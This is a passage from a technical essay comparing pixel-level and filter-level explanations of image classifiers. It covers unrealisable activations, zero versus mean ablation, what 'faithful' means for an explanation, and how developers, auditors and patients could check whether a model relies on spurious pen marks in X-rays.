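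Recording the activations before and after a pixel edit separates the two. Where pooling leads straight to the weighted sum, the change in the lead of P over Q is exactly

Σ (w_Pk − w_Qk) Δa_k

where Δa_k is the change in filter k's pooled activation. Suppose that painting a patch changes the toy network's activations from (4, 3, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 1, 1.8). A's lead falls by 3.5, from 3.0 to −0.5, and the class changes to B. The rise in filter 4 accounts for 2.7 of the fall, and the drop in filter 1 for the other 0.8. The same calculation on the painted blackbird would have shown how much of the change came from adding blue and how much from covering red. It needs only one extra pass through the network.

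### Activations that no image can produce

Any grid of permitted pixel values is a valid input, so a classifier can always process an edited image, even one that looks nothing like a photograph. The activations it computes therefore come from an actual image. Editing the activations directly, by contrast, may make them unrealisable, meaning that no image could produce them.

Editing filters can produce combinations of activations that editing pixels cannot. Suppose a red filter computes red minus blue on a patch, a blue filter computes blue minus red on the same patch, and both replace negative results with zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. A red patch (0.9 red, 0.1 blue) gives activations of 0.8 and 0. Painting it blue gives 0 and 0.8, and painting it purple, with 0.9 of each colour, gives 0 and 0. A filter edit can add 0.8 to the blue filter's activation and leave the red filter's alone,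 which gives 0.8 and 0.8. No colour can produce this result, because red minus blue and blue minus red cannot both be positive.

Pooling relaxes the restriction, because red and blue can occur in different places. If one of four cells is red and another is blue, both averages are 0.2. An image can then produce the edited activations, but it does so with a blue patch somewhere else, while the red patch stays red. Some combinations are still impossible, because the two responses never add up to more than 1 in any cell. Their averages can't either, so no image gives averages of 0.8 and 0.8.

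Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this problem is very general. Suppose that the natural values of two activations fill a disc with a radius of 1. Taking the first value from a point on the disc's right edge and the second from a point on its top edge gives a point about 1.41 from the centre, well outside the disc. Combining values this way eventually gives a point outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each value can vary over its full range whatever the others are. The set of possible images is such a box, since each pixel can take any permitted value regardless of its neighbours, so Kelly and Chockler can switch each pixel on or off independently and always get a valid input. The set of natural photographs is not a box, however, so a masked image can still be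 an unusual input for the network.

An explanation can still be valid when it relies on an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range harmless if it doesn't change what the later layers compute and the claim is only about their output. With 512 filters and 200 classes, the probabilities depend on at most 199 differences between logits, so the activations can change in at least 313 independent directions without affecting the probabilities. In the toy network, raising filter 2 from 3 to 50 changes no probability, though there may be no photograph that activates it so strongly.

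Their example of a harmful departure is a small network that assigns class A when the sum of its three hidden units is positive. The third unit adds the first two inputs, subtracts the last two, and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs zero for both natural examples of A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). To turn an example of class B into A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero. The class therefore changes to A because of a unit that is inactive for every natural example of A. The network's other example of B also changes to A, but through a unit that is active for natural examples, so the same edit can be misleading for one input and not for another.

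Tariq and colleagues' edit can't open a hidden route through normally silent units, because no further units follow the pooled activations. Each filter has the same weight for a class whether or not an image could have produced its activation. This protection applies only to the last layer. They suggest that their method could find filters in any layer, and the standard VGG16 has dense layers after the convolutions. In either case, an unnatural combination of activations could switch on such units.

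One way to check realisability is to decode the edited activations into a picture and run that picture through the network. Gu and colleagues did this with their sparse features. Features of individual image squares moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Features of the whole image, which they changed through combinations of local ones, did so in 87.0% of cases. They also pushed whole-image features directly along the gradient, the direction that should raise them fastest. When the push exceeded about 1% of the activations' overall size, the decoded pictures broke down and the response weakened. The decoder causes some of these failures, so the figures don't measure realisability alone, but they show that an edit that has the calculated effect on activations may lose it when converted to pixels.

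Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far their edited activations are from natural ones and test their edits in several contexts. They also tried penalising the distance between an edited state and the average of natural states with the desired properties. On artificial data with ten classes, the penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. A similar penalty for MI filters could compare the edited activations of each blackbird image with the activations of real cowbird images.

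### Zero, the mean or another image's value

Switching a filter off also means setting its output to some value, and that value has to be meaningful to the network. The MC test uses zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since nothing makes it neutral. The main alternatives are the filter's mean output over many images and its output on another image, which researchers call a resampled value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds the constant that least harms the network's predictions, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds the activation's most common value.

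Setting activations to zero is easier to justify in a convolutional network than in a language model, because the network replaces negative sums with zero, so its filters often output zero anyway. But Hesse and colleagues found that some filters output zero because a pattern suppresses them, so a zero doesn't always mean that a feature is absent. The MC mask for the blackbird also sets 499 of 512 filters to zero at once, which probably no photograph would do.

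Whether a filter is set to zero or to its mean activation can change which filters appear to determine the class. Suppose the average activations of the toy network's four filters are 1, 3, 1 and 2.5. Setting filter 1 to zero changed the class to B, but replacing it with its mean only reduces A's lead from 3.0 to 0.6, so the class stays A. Setting filter 4 to zero did not change the class, but replacing it with its mean gives B a lead of 0.75.

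The formulas for keeping only a set S of filters show why. With constants left out, the lead of P over Q is

Σ_S (w_Pk − w_Qk) a_k

if the other filters are at zero, and

L̄ + Σ_S (w_Pk − w_Qk)(a_k − ā_k)

if they are at their means, where ā_k is filter k's mean and L̄ is the lead when every filter is at its mean. With means, a filter counts by how far its response departs from the usual one. A silent filter can therefore count, if it usually responds. Keeping filter 1 alone no longer preserves class A, since B leads by 0.75, but keeping filters 1 and 4 does. This is the same set, {1, 4}, that the strict logical definition gave when activations could take any value. Mean replacement thus recovers the missing feature that zero replacement hides. It would also make it harder for one faint filter to carry a prediction alone, because a response close to the filter's average hardly moves the lead.

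The result of resampling depends on which image supplies the replacement value. Another photograph of A may have nearly the same activations as the original, in which case the replacement changes little. A photograph of B supplies activations that the original lacks, which makes the test contrastive. This resembles a region swap, except that it exchanges activations by filter instead of by position.

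The choice between replacing activations with zeros and with their means matters more when the means are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two replacements in seven language models. In five of them, the resulting performance drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models were very close to zero, so the two replacements were almost the same. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. In a convolutional layer whose activations are never negative, every filter that ever responds has a mean above zero, so the two replacements may give different results.

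The choice of replacement value matters most when an experimenter keeps a few parts of a network and replaces the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested this on a transformer. Keeping the same selected parts preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the rest were replaced with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. When the selected parts were replaced instead, the results for the three choices differed by at most seven percentage points. The MC test keeps a few filters and replaces the rest, so it is the type of test that depends heavily on this choice, and zeros gave the most favourable result of the three in the transformer. VGG16 is a different kind of network, and nobody appears to have repeated the MC test on it with means, which would require no new training.

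The most thorough study for vision models, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), shares an author with the filter method. MambaVision combines convolutional layers with attention and Mamba blocks. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of each block, a larger unit than a filter, with its mean over 256 images and measured accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the smallest model, accuracy fell by an average of 0.34 percentage points per block.

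They then tested whether the loss depended on what the block had computed. As a control, they shuffled the entries of the change among the block's channels, which preserved its size and place but not its content. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled and real changes did almost the same damage, differing by 0.016 points on average. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real change did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the control can detect an effect of content. In DeiT-Small's first layer, however, the shuffled change caused a loss of 10.1 points and the real one only 1.4. Replacing a single MambaVision block also did too little damage for a large difference to be possible. Relative to the damage, content mattered about as much for accuracy in MambaVision as in Swin-T.

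Replacing outputs with resampled values gave almost the same ranking of the smallest model's 12 blocks as replacing them with means (correlation 0.96), but did significantly more damage in seven blocks and less in none. Kousar and Zia expected the extra damage, since resampling changes outputs more. If an output typically differs from its mean by 1 unit, two independent outputs differ by about √2, or 1.41. The finding about which block matters most is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much it matters.

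Blocks also compensate for one another. Replacing all six attention blocks caused a 20.6-point drop, about seven times the sum of the drops from replacing each one separately. By contrast, when logits are computed directly from pooled activations, the effects of several filter edits add up.

Tariq and colleagues disabled random filters for comparison but didn't match them in this way. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) comes closer for a convolutional network. It replaced selected channels with their means and compared them with equally many random channels, chosen so that removing either set harmed recognition of normal-sized objects by roughly the same amount. The selected channels mattered slightly but consistently more for rescaled objects.

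For pixels, Kelly and Chockler define a version of the sufficient set that must keep the class under every fill in a chosen collection. This suggests a stricter standard for filters. An MC set that kept the class whether the other filters were replaced with zeros, means or resampled values would be much stronger evidence than one that kept it with zeros alone.

### Three things "faithful" can mean

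Tariq and colleagues argue that methods that only alter the input "may not be aligned with how the model is making decisions". They consider their own explanations more trustworthy because they probe the network's internals. Whether that makes an explanation more faithful depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe accurately.

Using the network's internal quantities isn't enough to make an explanation faithful, because the method may not have selected the right ones. Any set of filters would meet that standard, including 13 chosen at random. SCOUT and Grad-CAM would meet it too, since both use internal activations, and Tariq and colleagues criticise both.

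Filter explanations also do well on a stronger requirement, that an explanation predict the effect of an internal change. The effect on the logits of an edit made after pooling can be calculated exactly, and disabling the MC filters for a species reduced recognition of that species. Internal explanations also carry over from one image to another. Leino and colleagues switched off units in VGG16's first dense layer in order of influence, ranking them either for each image or by their average influence over the class. The class score fell almost equally fast with both rankings. When they did the same with pixels, the class-wide ranking worked much less well than the individual ones. This makes sense because a pelican's beak can be anywhere in the picture, while a unit has the same position in the layer for every image.

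*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels from a single photograph of a Birman cat, using only the area that shows its tail. Switching off last-layer channels in that order systematically changed the probability of "Birman" across the other test photographs, whose pixels were not edited.

One of Leino and colleagues' axioms requires a measure of influence to depend only on how the network behaves on the kind of inputs it normally receives, because its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. Switching off units, as they do in their own test, takes the network outside that range. An accurate prediction about a switched-off filter may therefore be of little use for explaining how the network classifies any photograph.

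The most demanding requirement is that the explanation predicts the classifier's behaviour on new images. The only such evidence Tariq and colleagues report comes from a few repainted birds, and the results were mixed. Gu and colleagues' test on unseen photographs is a better model, although it measures whether an explanation predicts a feature's activation, not the class. A similar test for MI filters would use photographs of blackbirds with and without a bluish tinge and check whether the explanation predicts which ones the network misclassifies.

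Defenders of pixel methods can reply that users need to know how the classifier behaves on real inputs. The rescaled toy network supports this reply. It classifies every image exactly as the original does but has a different MI filter. A method that uses only inputs and outputs would explain both networks identically, and there is no difference between them for someone who only receives the classifier's decisions. A pixel edit also comes with one confirmed prediction, because the classifier does assign the edited image to the target class.

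But a pixel edit produces only one image, and often an unrealistic one. A photograph with a grey patch over the bird's head is as artificial as a list of activations that no image could produce. One altered image can also reveal little about the next. In Kelly and Chockler's example, the classification changed from ladybug to newt when a few more of the ladybug's original pixels were restored. A filter that responds to branches suggests a group of photographs to test. Filter edits are therefore better for suggesting what a classifier relies on, and edits to realistic images are better for confirming it.

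### Which edit suits whom

Tariq and colleagues warn that a network trained on chest X-rays with doctors' pen marks could learn to rely on the marks. A developer, an auditor and a patient would each need to investigate this reliance differently.

The developer has the weights, and filter edits take little enough computation to run on every X-ray in an archive. If a filter that responds to pen marks has a large weight for "disease", the developer can set the filter to its mean and count how many diagnoses change. Tariq and colleagues suggest permanently disabling a faulty filter or retraining it. Other decisions may depend on a disabled filter, so the developer should measure accuracy on all classes afterwards. The developer can then erase the marks from some of the X-rays to check whether the repaired network still responds to them through other filters.

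An auditor without access to the network's internals can't edit filters, but can still run a search like Kelly and Chockler's, which needs only the predicted class and its confidence. If a pen mark on an X-ray were enough for the diagnosis, the search would probably highlight it. The auditor could then erase the mark from many diseased X-rays, add one to healthy X-rays, and count how many diagnoses change. This can show that the marks matter, but not which part of the network is responsible. Each altered image requires a separate query, so a limit on queries restricts how many images the auditor can test. If the company disclosed the pooled activations for the test images and the last layer's weights, the auditor could also edit filters without seeing the convolutional layers.

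A filter's number is useless to the patient, but two versions of the same X-ray, one with the pen mark and one without, are easy to understand. If they receive different diagnoses, the patient has grounds to challenge the decision. The edited version should look like an ordinary X-ray, because if a grey patch covered the mark, the network might have reacted to the patch. If the decision depended on the lung itself, an edited X-ray can show what the classifier would have counted as healthy. Unlike the applicant who was refused a loan, however, the patient may be unable to make that change.
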